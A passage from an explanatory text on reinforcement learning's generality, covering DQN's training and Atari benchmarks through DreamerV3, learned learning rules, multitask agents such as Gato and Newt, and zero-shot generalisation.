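Each of these numbers is an action value, written Q(s, a). It is an estimate of the total discounted reward the agent will get if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. Action values are for moves, unlike the values in the noughts and crosses table, which were for positions. If the action values were correct, the agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest value.

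At first the weights are random and the values mean nothing. Training compares each estimate with a slightly better-informed one, called the target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

loss = (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

Suppose the agent fires, earns a reward of 1, and arrives in a new situation s′ where the best action has a value of 5. With γ = 0.99, the target y is 1 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95. If the network's estimate for firing was 5, it was 0.95 too low, and training changes the weights to reduce the squared error. When the game ends, there is no next situation, so the target is the last reward.

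Here θ stands for the current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy, the target network. Raising one estimate tends to raise similar ones, including those used to compute the target, so without the older copy the target would move every time the network got closer to it. The version of DQN that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 refreshed the copy only once every 10,000 updates.

DQN also keeps a replay memory of its most recent million frames and trains on random batches of 32 experiences from it. One experience can contribute to many updates, and the random draws break up long runs of nearly identical screens. They also weaken a feedback loop in which an agent that favours moving left learns almost entirely from the left side of the screen. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, switching off the replay memory made performance much worse.

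DQN uses a crude rule for exploration. All its actions are random at first, then the share of random actions falls to 10 per cent over the first million frames and stays there for the rest of training.

### How to score dozens of games at once

Raw Atari scores are on very different scales. DQN's best game of Pong ended at 21, while the human player in the same comparison scored 28,010 at Seaquest, a submarine game. Researchers therefore use a human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0 per cent and a human reference player at 100 per cent:

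100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

If random play scores 100, the human 1,100 and the agent 850, the agent gets 750/1,000, or 75 per cent. The last column below shows the formula's results for the average scores that Mnih and colleagues published for their seven games.

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
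| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

The mean of that column is 143 per cent, well above human level, but DQN beat the human on only three of the seven games, and the median is 53 per cent. An agent that scores 2,000 per cent on one game and 10 per cent on four others has a mean of 408 per cent and a median of 10 per cent. Some Atari games have no practical limit on the score, so one or two of them can account for most of a mean. The median also has a weakness, because it does not change if the lowest scores fall further.

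The human reference score is also modest. For the seven games, it was the median score of an expert game player after about two hours of practice on each. An agent that reaches 100 per cent has matched a good player who is fairly new to the game, and its score is still far below the record.

### The 49-game test

The 2015 test used the same architecture and hyperparameters for 49 games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game on 50 million frames. The agent saw only every fourth frame, so this came to about 38 days of continuous play per game. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It reached at least 75 per cent of the human score on 29.

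DQN's human-normalised scores ranged from zero in Montezuma's Revenge to above 2,500 per cent in Video Pinball. To score anything in Montezuma's Revenge, the player must first climb down ladders, cross a gap and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key. Random joystick movements almost never produce the whole sequence, so the agent never got a reward to learn from. Mnih and colleagues had already noticed that DQN did worst at games that need a long-term strategy.

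The first version of the agent, in 2013, used nearly the same hyperparameters for every game. It chose an action every four frames, except in Space Invaders, where the lasers blink and that interval made them invisible in every frame the agent saw. Mnih and colleagues changed the interval to three for that game. The 2015 version merged neighbouring frames, which removed the need for the exception.

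When training on each game, Mnih and colleagues also replaced all positive rewards with 1 and all negative ones with −1. This let them use a single learning rate (another name for the step size) for games with very different scores, but it reduced the agent's skill somewhat, because the agent could not tell a target worth 10 points from one worth 1,000.

One objection to DQN's results is that DeepMind chose the hyperparameters by informal trials on five of the 49 games it later reported. The same objection applies to almost every later agent. It is fairly weak for DQN, because the other 44 games played no part in the choice and DQN did well on many of them. However, those 44 were still Atari games, with the same screen, joystick and kind of score.

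### What DQN owed to Atari

*State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang et al., 2015) tested how much of DQN's success depended on a deep network. It used a fixed, hand-designed set of visual features that recorded which coloured blobs were on the screen, where they lay relative to one another, and how those relations had changed over the last few frames. With these features, a linear learner, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, performed about as well as early DQN.

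DQN's result is still valid, because Liang and colleagues built their features after studying what its network could represent. But the result is also evidence of a fit between the network and what the games have in common, and part of DQN's generality across Atari came from that fit. Atari games are mostly about small coloured objects that touch or miss each other, and a good description of such objects is enough for many of them. Wolpert's warning was about this kind of fit.

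Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has objected more broadly that such games are constrained domains. An Atari agent is given its actions and score, and it can also restart the game any number of times. None of this is true of most human work. The objection is correct, and better Atari scores cannot answer it, but running the same algorithm in more varied domains can answer part of it.

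Another problem with Atari is that the original emulator behaves identically every time, so a program can succeed by memorising one long sequence of moves. Mnih and colleagues said that a rival method, which evolved networks instead of training them, relied heavily on such sequences. Many later tests use "sticky actions", in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, usually with a probability of 25 per cent, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong.

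### Planning without the rules

DQN reacts to the screen without looking ahead, which is a serious handicap in board games. Traditional chess programs combined a search function, which simulated possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which scored each resulting position (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). In Deep Blue, people wrote the evaluation function by hand.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, still used search but learned how to evaluate positions. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. The search uses both to choose which continuations to explore, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's results and its prediction is closer to the game's actual outcome. As the network improves,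 the search also improves and gives the network better moves to learn from.

AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, with a new network for each game. Unlike AlphaGo, it needed no human games. The only setting DeepMind changed between games was the amount of random noise that encouraged exploration, which it scaled to the typical number of legal moves. In chess, AlphaZero learned from about 44 million games in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips.

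People still had to supply the rules, because the search has to compute the position each move leads to. That is easy for chess, but there is no convenient set of rules for predicting the next Atari screen. MuZero, which DeepMind first described in 2019, learned a model to use in place of the rules. Its network compresses the current observation into an internal state, then predicts how each action would change that state and what reward would follow. The network is trained to predict only the quantities the search uses, not to reproduce the board or the screen.

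MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and, when trained separately, set a new record on Atari. That record took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play. MuZero still scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge. Searching ahead doesn't help much if the learned model's training data contained no rewards.

### Exploration without a hand-set schedule

By this time the standard set had grown to 57 games, and every general method had failed on the same few. Agent57, another DeepMind system, was the first to beat the human reference on all 57 (Badia et al., 2020). Beating it on every game is a stricter standard than a high mean or median score, because a single failure is enough to miss it.

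DQN used the same fixed exploration schedule in every game. Agent57 trains a family of policies, some mainly to score points and others with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The policies also have different discount factors, which set how much weight distant rewards get. A simple selection procedure makes more use of the policies that have recently earned the most. In Montezuma's Revenge it can select the more exploratory policies early on, while in a game with frequent rewards it can quickly switch to policies that collect them.

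The mechanism replaces a decision that people used to make, but it needs an enormous amount of data. *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski et al., 2022) reports that Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to beat the human reference on every game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 42 years of play, compared with 38 days for DQN and two hours of practice for the human players. The paper's own agent, developed from Agent57, needed about 200 times fewer frames, but that was still far more practice than the human players had.

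### One configuration for eight domains

An algorithm tuned for video games still usually needed new hyperparameters before it would work on a simulated robot, and finding them took expertise and a lot of computing. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, designed DreamerV3 to avoid this retuning.

Dreamer consists of three networks that learn at the same time. A world model compresses what the agent observes and predicts what will happen after each action, including the reward. A critic estimates how valuable each predicted situation is, and an actor chooses actions. The actor and critic train inside the world model, on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps, so each stretch of real experience yields a lot of training. Unlike MuZero, Dreamer does not search ahead when it acts. It also learns mostly by reconstructing its observations,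 so it can learn even when rewards are rare.

The main obstacle to a single configuration is scale. One task pays rewards of 0.01 and another pays thousands, and settings that suit one will break the other. DQN's clipping solved this by throwing information away. Dreamer instead compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 10 into about 2.4 and 1,000 into about 6.9, which preserves their order without letting the larger number overwhelm the network. Small numbers hardly change. For rewards and values, Dreamer uses the inverse function to space out a row of bins and learns the probability of each bin, so the size of the weight changes doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

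Exploration needs similar treatment. Dreamer gives the actor a small bonus for varying its choices, and this bonus has to stay in proportion to the returns, the totals of reward that the actor tries to maximise. Dreamer therefore divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so that a few extreme results don't distort the scale. It leaves returns unchanged when that range is below 1, because dividing by a tiny number would magnify noise in a task where the agent has yet to find any reward.

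Hafner and colleagues tested the result on more than 150 tasks.

| Domain | Tasks | Budget per task (frames or steps) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 games | 200 million | Beat MuZero |
| ProcGen (games with random levels) | 16 games | 50 million | Beat the tuned specialists |
| DMLab (3D mazes and similar) | 30 tasks | 100 million | Beat agents that used 1 billion |
| Atari100k | 26 games | 400,000 | Second to EfficientZero |
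| Robot control from body sensors | 20 tasks | 1 million | Matched the best |
| Robot control from images | 20 tasks | 1 million | Beat the best |
| BSuite (tests of specific abilities) | 23 environments | Varies | Beat the best |
| Minecraft | Finding a diamond | 100 million | First success from scratch |

EfficientZero's lead on Atari100k is hard to interpret because the algorithm changes its hyperparameters during training and resets levels early. Hafner and colleagues also ran PPO, a standard RL algorithm known for being robust, with one fixed configuration that they had tuned to work across domains. Dreamer beat PPO in all eight domains, so its success was not just a matter of being the first to try fixed settings.

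In Minecraft, a player gathers materials and makes better and better tools in a randomly generated world. Diamonds come at the end of a chain of 12 items, and experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one. All ten Dreamer agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, each using one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier system, VPT, needed recordings of human players and 720 graphics processors for nine days.

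Hafner and colleagues made the game easier in some ways. They gave a reward for each of the 12 items, reduced the controls to 25 actions, let the agent craft an item with a single command, and made blocks break faster. In the normal game, a player has to hold the mouse button down for hundreds of steps to break a block. An agent choosing at random among 25 actions has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of doing that for 400 steps in a row. They argue, reasonably, that holding a button is not what makes Minecraft interesting, but a person who understood the task had to see this obstacle and remove it.

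### Who did the tuning?

*From Observations to Events* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, describes DreamerV3's single configuration as the product of tuning across many hyperparameter settings. Hafner and colleagues removed Dreamer's techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that each was critical for some tasks and irrelevant to others. This is what one would expect if the designers had fixed a series of failures one by one. If so, the configuration contains a good deal of knowledge about those benchmarks, even though it never changes between them.

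Some settings did change. The number of game copies running in parallel ranged from 1 to 64, and Hafner and colleagues chose the replay ratio, the amount of training per step of experience, to fit each benchmark's budget. Their tests suggest that these choices have little effect on whether Dreamer learns at all, although a higher replay ratio predictably improves the results. "Fixed hyperparameters" is therefore a fair description, as long as these exceptions are noted.

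The Minecraft result is the best evidence against the charge that DreamerV3 was tuned on its test tasks, because training there was too slow for extensive tuning and the default settings still worked. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) extends the evidence. It removes the part of the world model that reconstructs images and otherwise takes nearly all its settings from DreamerV3. It uses one configuration across its benchmarks, which include Meta-World, a set of 50 robot-arm tasks that Hafner and colleagues had not used.

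*From Observations to Events* separates tuning from testing more explicitly. Its extra hyperparameters come from a few trial runs on six Atari games, and the same values then worked well on robot control and on Craftax, a survival game. These results are stronger evidence of generality than results on more tasks would be if the designers had tuned on all of them.

### Learning the learning rule

In every system described so far, people wrote the rule that turns experience into new weights. "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a system that replaces that rule as well. It uses a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and sets the targets for the agent's next update. The meta-network does the job of the formula for y in DQN.

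The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. A large population of agents trains in parallel, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. The system measures how well they perform after their updates, works out how changing the meta-network would have improved the results, and makes that change. The agents also produce extra predictions with no preset meaning. Some of these came to indicate upcoming large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's behaviour would be.

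Once discovery ends, the meta-network's weights stay fixed and new agents train with it from scratch. Oh and colleagues describe some of their tests as "zero-shot", but the term applies only to the rule. The agents still need full training on each task, so this is generality in the first sense, with a network as the one learning algorithm.

A rule called Disco57, learned on the 57 Atari games, also worked on ProcGen and DMLab. Adding those two sets to the training games produced a second rule, Disco103. Oh and colleagues tested both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules outperformed many existing algorithms, and that training on more games, and more varied ones, produced stronger rules. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), described a rule that was learned from much simpler tasks, such as small grid worlds,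 and also worked on Atari.

Discovering a learning rule takes a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small independent follow-up, puts the experience used to discover the best Disco57 rule at about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. This computation is needed only once if the rule then works everywhere, as DQN's formula does, but the approach is much less attractive if discovery must be repeated for each new kind of problem.

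Gaspard's comparison gives some reason for doubt. He trained small agents with the released Disco103 rule and with DQN on six tasks, using five agents per method and 4 million steps each. DQN had the higher mean score on four: Breakout, Space Invaders, a lunar-landing simulation and a swinging-pendulum task. Disco103 scored higher on Q*bert and Seaquest. His conditions differed greatly from those for which Oh and colleagues developed the rule. On the Atari games, his agents read the console's memory instead of the screen, had much smaller networks and received far less training. Gaspard notes that a good rule can also fail because the agent's learning rate does not suit it. People still have to choose the learning rate, even when the rule is learned.

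He also asked whether discovery needs human-designed games. His 16 training games were random neural networks, screened to ensure that an agent could learn something in them. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games he tried, including six designed by people, but it lost to DQN on all six. The experiment shows that training on random games can improve a rule, but it used only one discovery run and less than 1 per cent of Disco57's experience, so it does not show how far the approach could go.

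*RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the code of existing algorithms and kept the versions that trained the best agents. The result is a readable program, which makes it easier to see what changed. Starting from DQN, PPO and SAC (an algorithm widely used for simulated robots), it improved the average score on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 32 per cent for DQN, 84 per cent for PPO and 40 per cent for SAC.

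But Li and colleagues ran a separate search for each task, so the 26 improved programs are specialists. Only the search procedure stayed the same across tasks, so it, rather than any program it produced, is the candidate for "the same algorithm" in the first sense of generality. The researchers also report that some of the programs worked on tasks outside their own search, which is better evidence of a general learning rule.

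The gains depended heavily on the starting point. When the search began from stronger public versions of SAC on nine tasks, the median gain fell to 2.6 per cent. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the search raised the score of the paper's own version from 5,094 to 9,054, but the public version scored 11,002 before any search. Luck also affected the scores. On a task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object, one evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

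## Can a single network learn many tasks at once?

Hafner and colleagues used one configuration of DreamerV3 for more than 150 tasks, but they trained a separate set of weights for each. The second sense of generality requires one set of weights that can do every task it was trained on.

People make three different claims about networks that learn many tasks at once. The first is that a single network can store many skills, which can be tested by comparing its final scores with those of specialists. The second is that the network learns each task faster because it is also learning the others, which can be tested by comparing it with specialists given the same amount of experience. The third is that its skills transfer to new tasks, which can be tested only by holding some tasks back from training. A big enough network might store 57 unrelated skills without any of them helping with another,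 or with a 58th.

### How tasks interfere

Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the current error. In a shared network, the same weight may affect every task, and updates for different tasks may move it in opposite directions, which researchers call interference. Suppose one game's error is (w − 1)² and another's is (w + 1)², so the ideal value of the weight w is 1 for the first game and −1 for the second. At w = 0, the first game's updates raise w and the second game's lower it by the same amount. The weight stays at 0, where the error is 1 on both games, although two separate networks could each reach zero error.

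A larger network can avoid the conflict by using different weights for different tasks, but only if its input shows which task it is doing. In Atari, the screen is enough because each game looks different. When a robot arm faces a desk with a drawer and a button, its observations must also indicate which of the two to use.

Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list two related difficulties. Updates from different tasks may point in different directions, and the mixture of experience keeps changing during training, so what the network has to fit keeps changing too.

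### When one game drowns out another

Tasks can also differ in how strongly they affect the weights. If a typical return is 10 in one game and 10,000 in another, and the network underestimates both by 10 per cent, its errors are 1 and 1,000. With a squared-error loss, the change to a weight is proportional to the error, so the second game moves the shared weights about a thousand times as far as the first. If the two games need opposite changes, the first game's change cancels only about 0.1 per cent of the second's. A smaller step size doesn't correct this imbalance, because it shrinks both changes by the same factor.

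DQN replaces every reward with 1 or −1, which removes part of the imbalance. But as Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, returns also depend on how often rewards arrive and how well the agent plays. A game that gives a point every second still outweighs one that gives a point every minute. Returns grow as the agent improves, so a scale fixed in advance will not stay right.

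PopArt adjusts the scale during training. For each game it keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns. The network predicts a normalised value n(s), which the agent converts back into ordinary points:

v(s) = σ·n(s) + μ

The training target becomes (G − μ)/σ, where G is the return. If σ is 2 in the low-scoring game and 2,000 in the high-scoring one, the errors of 1 and 1,000 both become 0.5. PopArt rescales policy updates in the same way.

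This creates a new problem, because μ and σ change as the agent improves. Suppose that μ is 100, σ is 50 and the network outputs 0.4 for some situation, which means a value of 120. If μ then rises to 200 and σ to 100, the same output means 240, even though the network has learned nothing new about that situation. PopArt prevents the jump by adjusting the network's last layer, with weights w and constant b, at the same moment:

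w′ = (σ/σ′)·w

b′ = (σ·b + μ − μ′)/σ′

The output changes from 0.4 to −0.8, and −0.8 × 100 + 200 is 120 again. The network's predictions in points do not change, but future errors are on the new scale.

Each game has its own μ, σ and value output, but all the games share one policy. The value outputs are needed only in training, so the trained agent doesn't need to be told which game it is playing. PopArt keeps a game from dominating the updates just because its scores are bigger, but two games can still conflict if they need opposite changes to the same weight.

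### Copying specialists into one network

Two methods from 2015 trained one network to play many Atari games by imitating agents trained on single games, rather than by trial and error. Policy distillation, developed by Andrei Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind, starts with a DQN agent trained on each game. A student network sees situations from these teachers' play and learns to match their preferences among the actions. Actor-Mimic, by Emilio Parisotto, Jimmy Ba and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, works similarly. It turns each teacher's action values into probabilities and trains the student to reproduce them. Since the probabilities add up to 1 in every game, high-scoring games don't produce larger targets than low-scoring ones.

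Rusu and colleagues distilled agents for up to ten games into one network. They reported that distilled networks could outperform both their teachers and a DQN agent trained jointly on the same games. This is good evidence that one network can hold good behaviour for many games, and it suggests that much of the difficulty of joint training lies in finding that behaviour rather than in fitting it into one network. It is little evidence of how fast one network could learn the games, because separate agents had already explored them.

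Actor-Mimic's student learned eight games and came close to its experts on most of them. Parisotto and colleagues also initialized DQN with a student's weights before training it on new games. The initialized network learned some of these games faster than a network starting from random weights, and others more slowly.

### Thirty mazes and 57 Atari games

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) trained a single network by RL on all the tasks of a benchmark at once, without giving it a label identifying the current task. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. The learner's policy has usually changed by the time the experience arrives, so IMPALA gives less weight to actions that the current policy would be less likely to choose. The system could process 250,000 frames a second, which made joint training practical.

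One benchmark was DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a 3D simulator, including navigation, following written instructions and laser tag. Espeholt and colleagues capped each human-normalised score at 100 per cent before averaging. The joint network averaged 46.5 per cent, and the 30 specialists averaged 44.5 per cent. The joint network was also ahead throughout training when compared at the same total amount of data, and it improved on the specialists in the language and laser-tag tasks. These results support the claims about both speed and storage.

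The margin is small, though. Espeholt and colleagues also report 49.4 per cent for a joint network whose hyperparameters were tuned automatically during training, but the specialists had no such tuning. The specialists shared settings chosen for the whole benchmark rather than for each task, which may have lowered their scores.

On Atari, by contrast, the joint network did worse than the specialists. With 200 million frames per game in both cases, its mean human-normalised score was 176.9 per cent, against 957.6 per cent for the specialists. Its median was only 59.7 per cent. The most likely reason for the different results on DMLab and Atari is that the DMLab tasks have more in common. They all have a first-person camera and the same physics, so learning to walk through a doorway in one is useful in others. Atari games differ in appearance, rules and what the joystick does.

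Hessel and colleagues then added PopArt to IMPALA.

| Test | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards (median) | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, original rewards (median) | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DMLab-30 (capped mean) | 58.4% | 72.8% |

(IMPALA's DMLab score is higher here than in the original experiment because Hessel and colleagues gave the agent a larger set of actions.)

The second row is the clearest evidence that large rewards can dominate training. With the original rewards, plain IMPALA learned almost nothing on at least half of the games, while PopArt's score fell very little. PopArt had to handle very different scales, as its estimate of μ went above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. Hessel and colleagues also tested a network with a separate value output for each game but no rescaling. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the extra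 outputs cannot explain PopArt's gain.

PopArt's median score was above the human reference, but agents trained separately on each game still did better. Espeholt and colleagues cite a median of 187 per cent for Reactor, one such agent from the same period. Hessel and colleagues count 11.4 billion training frames for the joint agent, as many as 57 DQN agents would use, but that covers only one member of a population of 24 that trained together to tune the hyperparameters. The whole population used roughly 270 billion. The experiment hardly tested transfer, because only two of the DMLab levels had held-out versions.

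### One network trained on recordings

By 2022, researchers were applying the methods behind language models to recorded play. A Decision Transformer treats control as sequence prediction. It predicts the next action from past observations, past actions and a desired return. During training, this is the return the recorded player went on to get. During play, the desired return is set high, which leads the network to choose actions typical of good play. The network can therefore learn from recordings of bad play without imitating them.

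*Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, by Kuang-Huei Lee and colleagues at Google, trained one such network on 41 Atari games, using data recorded from DQN agents throughout their training, from beginner to expert. The network reached roughly human level overall, comparable to specialists, and larger networks did better. It also adapted quickly to five held-out games through fine-tuning, which is evidence of transfer but required changing the weights. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that asking for a high return selects among behaviours in the data and cannot make up for exploration that never happened.

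Gato, which DeepMind introduced the same year in *A Generalist Agent* (Scott Reed and colleagues), covered a much wider range of tasks. A single network with 1.2 billion weights played Atari games, controlled simulated bodies and a real robot arm, captioned images and held conversations.

Gato handles such different material by turning everything into one sequence of tokens, the units a transformer processes:

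- Text is split into pieces of words, each with a number from 0 to 31,999.
- An image is cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order, and each patch takes one place in the sequence.
- A button press is already a whole number, and Gato uses it directly.
- A continuous quantity, such as the angle of a joint, is squeezed into the range from −1 to 1 and sorted into one of 1,024 bins. The bins have numbers that follow on from those for text.

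For a control task, the sequence alternates between observations and actions. Gato reads the current observation and predicts the action one token at a time. Software converts those tokens into a joystick move or a motor command, then adds the next observation to the sequence. When several tasks look alike, a recorded demonstration at the start of the sequence can indicate which one to perform.

Gato learned by behaviour cloning, which is supervised training to copy recorded actions. Its training error counted only its predictions of text and actions. Gato did not learn from reward, but RL agents had produced much of its control data. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, report that there were more than 63 million demonstrations and observe that copying limits a network to roughly the level of whoever produced the data.

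Gato scored over half as well as the expert on more than 450 of its 604 control tasks, or about three-quarters of them, on a scale where random play is zero. That is a fairly low bar. It is impressive that one network could store such varied skills, but the expert was still well ahead on many of the tasks. A network of the same design trained only on Atari beat the average human on considerably more games than Gato did, which suggests that training on so many tasks reduced Gato's performance.

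Reed and colleagues held back four tasks and fine-tuned Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Its earlier training generally helped on three: balancing a pole on a cart, an assembly task for a robot arm, and collecting apples in a 3D maze. It did not help with the Atari game Boxing. They had hoped that Gato could learn a new task from demonstrations placed in its input, with its weights fixed, but useful demonstrations were too long to fit. Gato therefore did not show generality in the third sense. (Later agents built on large pretrained models have gone further with unfamiliar games.)

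### Two hundred tasks by trial and error

Hansen and colleagues returned to learning from reward. They trained a single agent, Newt, online on 200 tasks. The tasks come from ten collections and include walking, moving objects with robot arms, steering through mazes and playing arcade games. Like Dreamer, Newt learns a world model, which it uses to plan a few steps ahead before each action. It has 20 million weights, which is small by current standards.

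Each task comes with a written instruction, such as "open the sliding door". With this instruction, the robot at the desk can tell which object to use. Removing the instructions lowered Newt's average score from 0.438 to 0.371, on a scale from 0 to 1. The losses were largest on tasks that could not be distinguished from observations alone.

Newt also learned from specialist agents. Hansen and colleagues first trained 200 single-task agents and recorded 4,020 demonstrations from them. Newt trained on these demonstrations before it began acting for itself. After that, demonstrations made up half of every training batch, and Newt's policy was partly trained to imitate the recorded actions. Newt therefore did not learn from scratch, although its own trial and error also contributed.

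Newt beat the other joint agents in the comparison, including a version of PPO tuned for these tasks. It did much worse against specialists. The table gives average scores after the same total number of steps, shared among all 200 tasks.

| Tasks | Newt, 20 million | Specialists, 20 million | Newt, 100 million | Specialists, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (mostly simulated bodies) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
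| ManiSkill3 (mostly robot arms) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Box2D (walking and landing) | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Atari | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| All 200 tasks | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

At 100 million steps, the specialists led in all ten collections. With ten times as much experience, they reached 0.80, so Newt had a little over half the skill possible on its tasks. Newt learned something useful for most of the tasks through joint training, but not enough to replace the specialists.

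Newt's early lead on DMControl and ManiSkill3 may be partly due to tasks with related bodies or objects speeding up one another's learning. But Newt also started with demonstrations and the specialists did not, and the comparison cannot separate the two advantages. Hansen and colleagues suspect that Newt did badly on Atari and Box2D because those tasks have little in common with the rest. Their Atari set-up made sharing between tasks harder still, since the agent read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen, and the same byte can mean different things in two games.

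Larger networks and larger training batches helped Newt, up to a point, so scale may explain some of the gap. Dividing the network might also help, and *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) does this by building its model of the environment from modules. Obando-Ceron and colleagues looked instead at what the shared network learns to represent. During training, their agent, MR.Q, predicts the next situation and the reward, as a world model does, but it uses these predictions only to make the network's internal description of each situation more useful, never to plan.

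On the same 200 tasks, MR.Q scored 0.11 after 2 million steps, compared with 0.08 for Newt. It kept a smaller lead for most of training, but the two ended at about the same level. In tests on smaller groups of tasks, removing the part of MR.Q that makes the predictions left many units in its value network permanently inactive, so the network used less of its capacity. This loss of capacity is plausibly one reason joint training falls short, but MR.Q's faster start and similar final score do not suggest that it closes the gap with specialists.

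### From trained tasks to new ones

Hansen and colleagues also held back 20 tasks. Without practice on them, Newt scored 0.192 on average, while an untrained agent scored 0.013. They then fine-tuned Newt on each task separately, using RL without demonstrations. After 100,000 steps it scored 0.868, compared with 0.480 for an agent that started from scratch. Experience with 200 tasks clearly made the new ones quicker to learn, although Newt was not good at them before fine-tuning.

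Newt's success could depend heavily on the wording of an instruction. In one group of pushing tasks, it succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts when the instruction named the unfamiliar object correctly. When Hansen and colleagues instead called the object a "cube", a word from Newt's training, it succeeded in 21 per cent. In a group of pick-and-place tasks, the same substitution reduced success from 10.5 per cent to zero. Newt had seen only one fixed instruction for each training task, so it had little chance to learn what the words meant.

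Obando-Ceron and colleagues repeated the test with 28 held-out tasks and agents that had trained for 10 million steps instead of 100 million. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, MR.Q's score rose from 0.13 to 0.55 and Newt's from 0.09 to 0.48. In the original test, Newt reached 0.868 after the same amount of fine-tuning. The difference between Newt's two scores could come from the choice of tasks or from the shorter training beforehand, so neither is a general measure of how well joint training transfers. Neither experiment tested whether the fine-tuned networks could still do the original 200 tasks or had lost that ability to catastrophic interference.

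## Does a trained agent cope with tasks it has never seen?

Only Newt's scores before fine-tuning, which were low, bear on generality in the third sense. Performance without further training also matters in practice. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that trial and error in the real world is often too slow or too dangerous, so an agent has to be reasonably competent from the start, even if it will go on learning. Engineers may also need to audit a network only once if its weights stay fixed, rather than after every change.

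### Training contexts and test contexts

Kirk and colleagues describe a family of related tasks as a contextual Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an RL task. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the rewards, and the probability that an action in one situation leads to another situation. The contextual version adds a context, c, which identifies one task in the family. In a game that generates its own levels, c can be the random seed, the number from which the program builds a level. In a robot simulator, c might be a list of physical quantities such as friction and weight. The context changes only between episodes (runs from start to finish).

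In a test of generalisation, the agent trains on one set of contexts, C_train, and then plays another, C_test, with its weights fixed. If R(π, C) is the average total reward of policy π over a set of contexts C, the generalisation gap is

Gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

An agent that completes 95 per cent of its training levels and 70 per cent of the test levels has a gap of 25 points. The gap alone can be misleading. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly on both sets, and a gap can also shrink because the test levels are easier. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the test score as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

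Under their definition of "zero-shot", the policy can use everything it has observed since the episode began, so an agent may adapt during its first attempt but cannot carry anything over to a second.

### What can be new about a task

A new level changes the layout of the world and perhaps its appearance. New dynamics change how the world responds to actions, such as when a robot carries a heavier load. A new reward changes the goal. A new game usually changes all of these.

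Researchers have studied some of these changes much more than others. Of the 55 environments Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the layout or starting position and 29 varied the appearance, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. None varied the reward alone. They attribute the imbalance partly to convenience, since a program can rearrange objects more easily than it can alter a physics engine. When the reward changes, the agent also needs some signal of the new goal, such as Newt's written instructions.

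The distance between training and test also matters. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simulated robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times. The test at 1.0 requires interpolation, because it lies between the training values, while the test at 2.0 requires extrapolation. In an intermediate case, an agent might train with heavy robots on dry floors and light robots on wet floors, then face a heavy robot on a wet floor, which is a new combination of familiar conditions.

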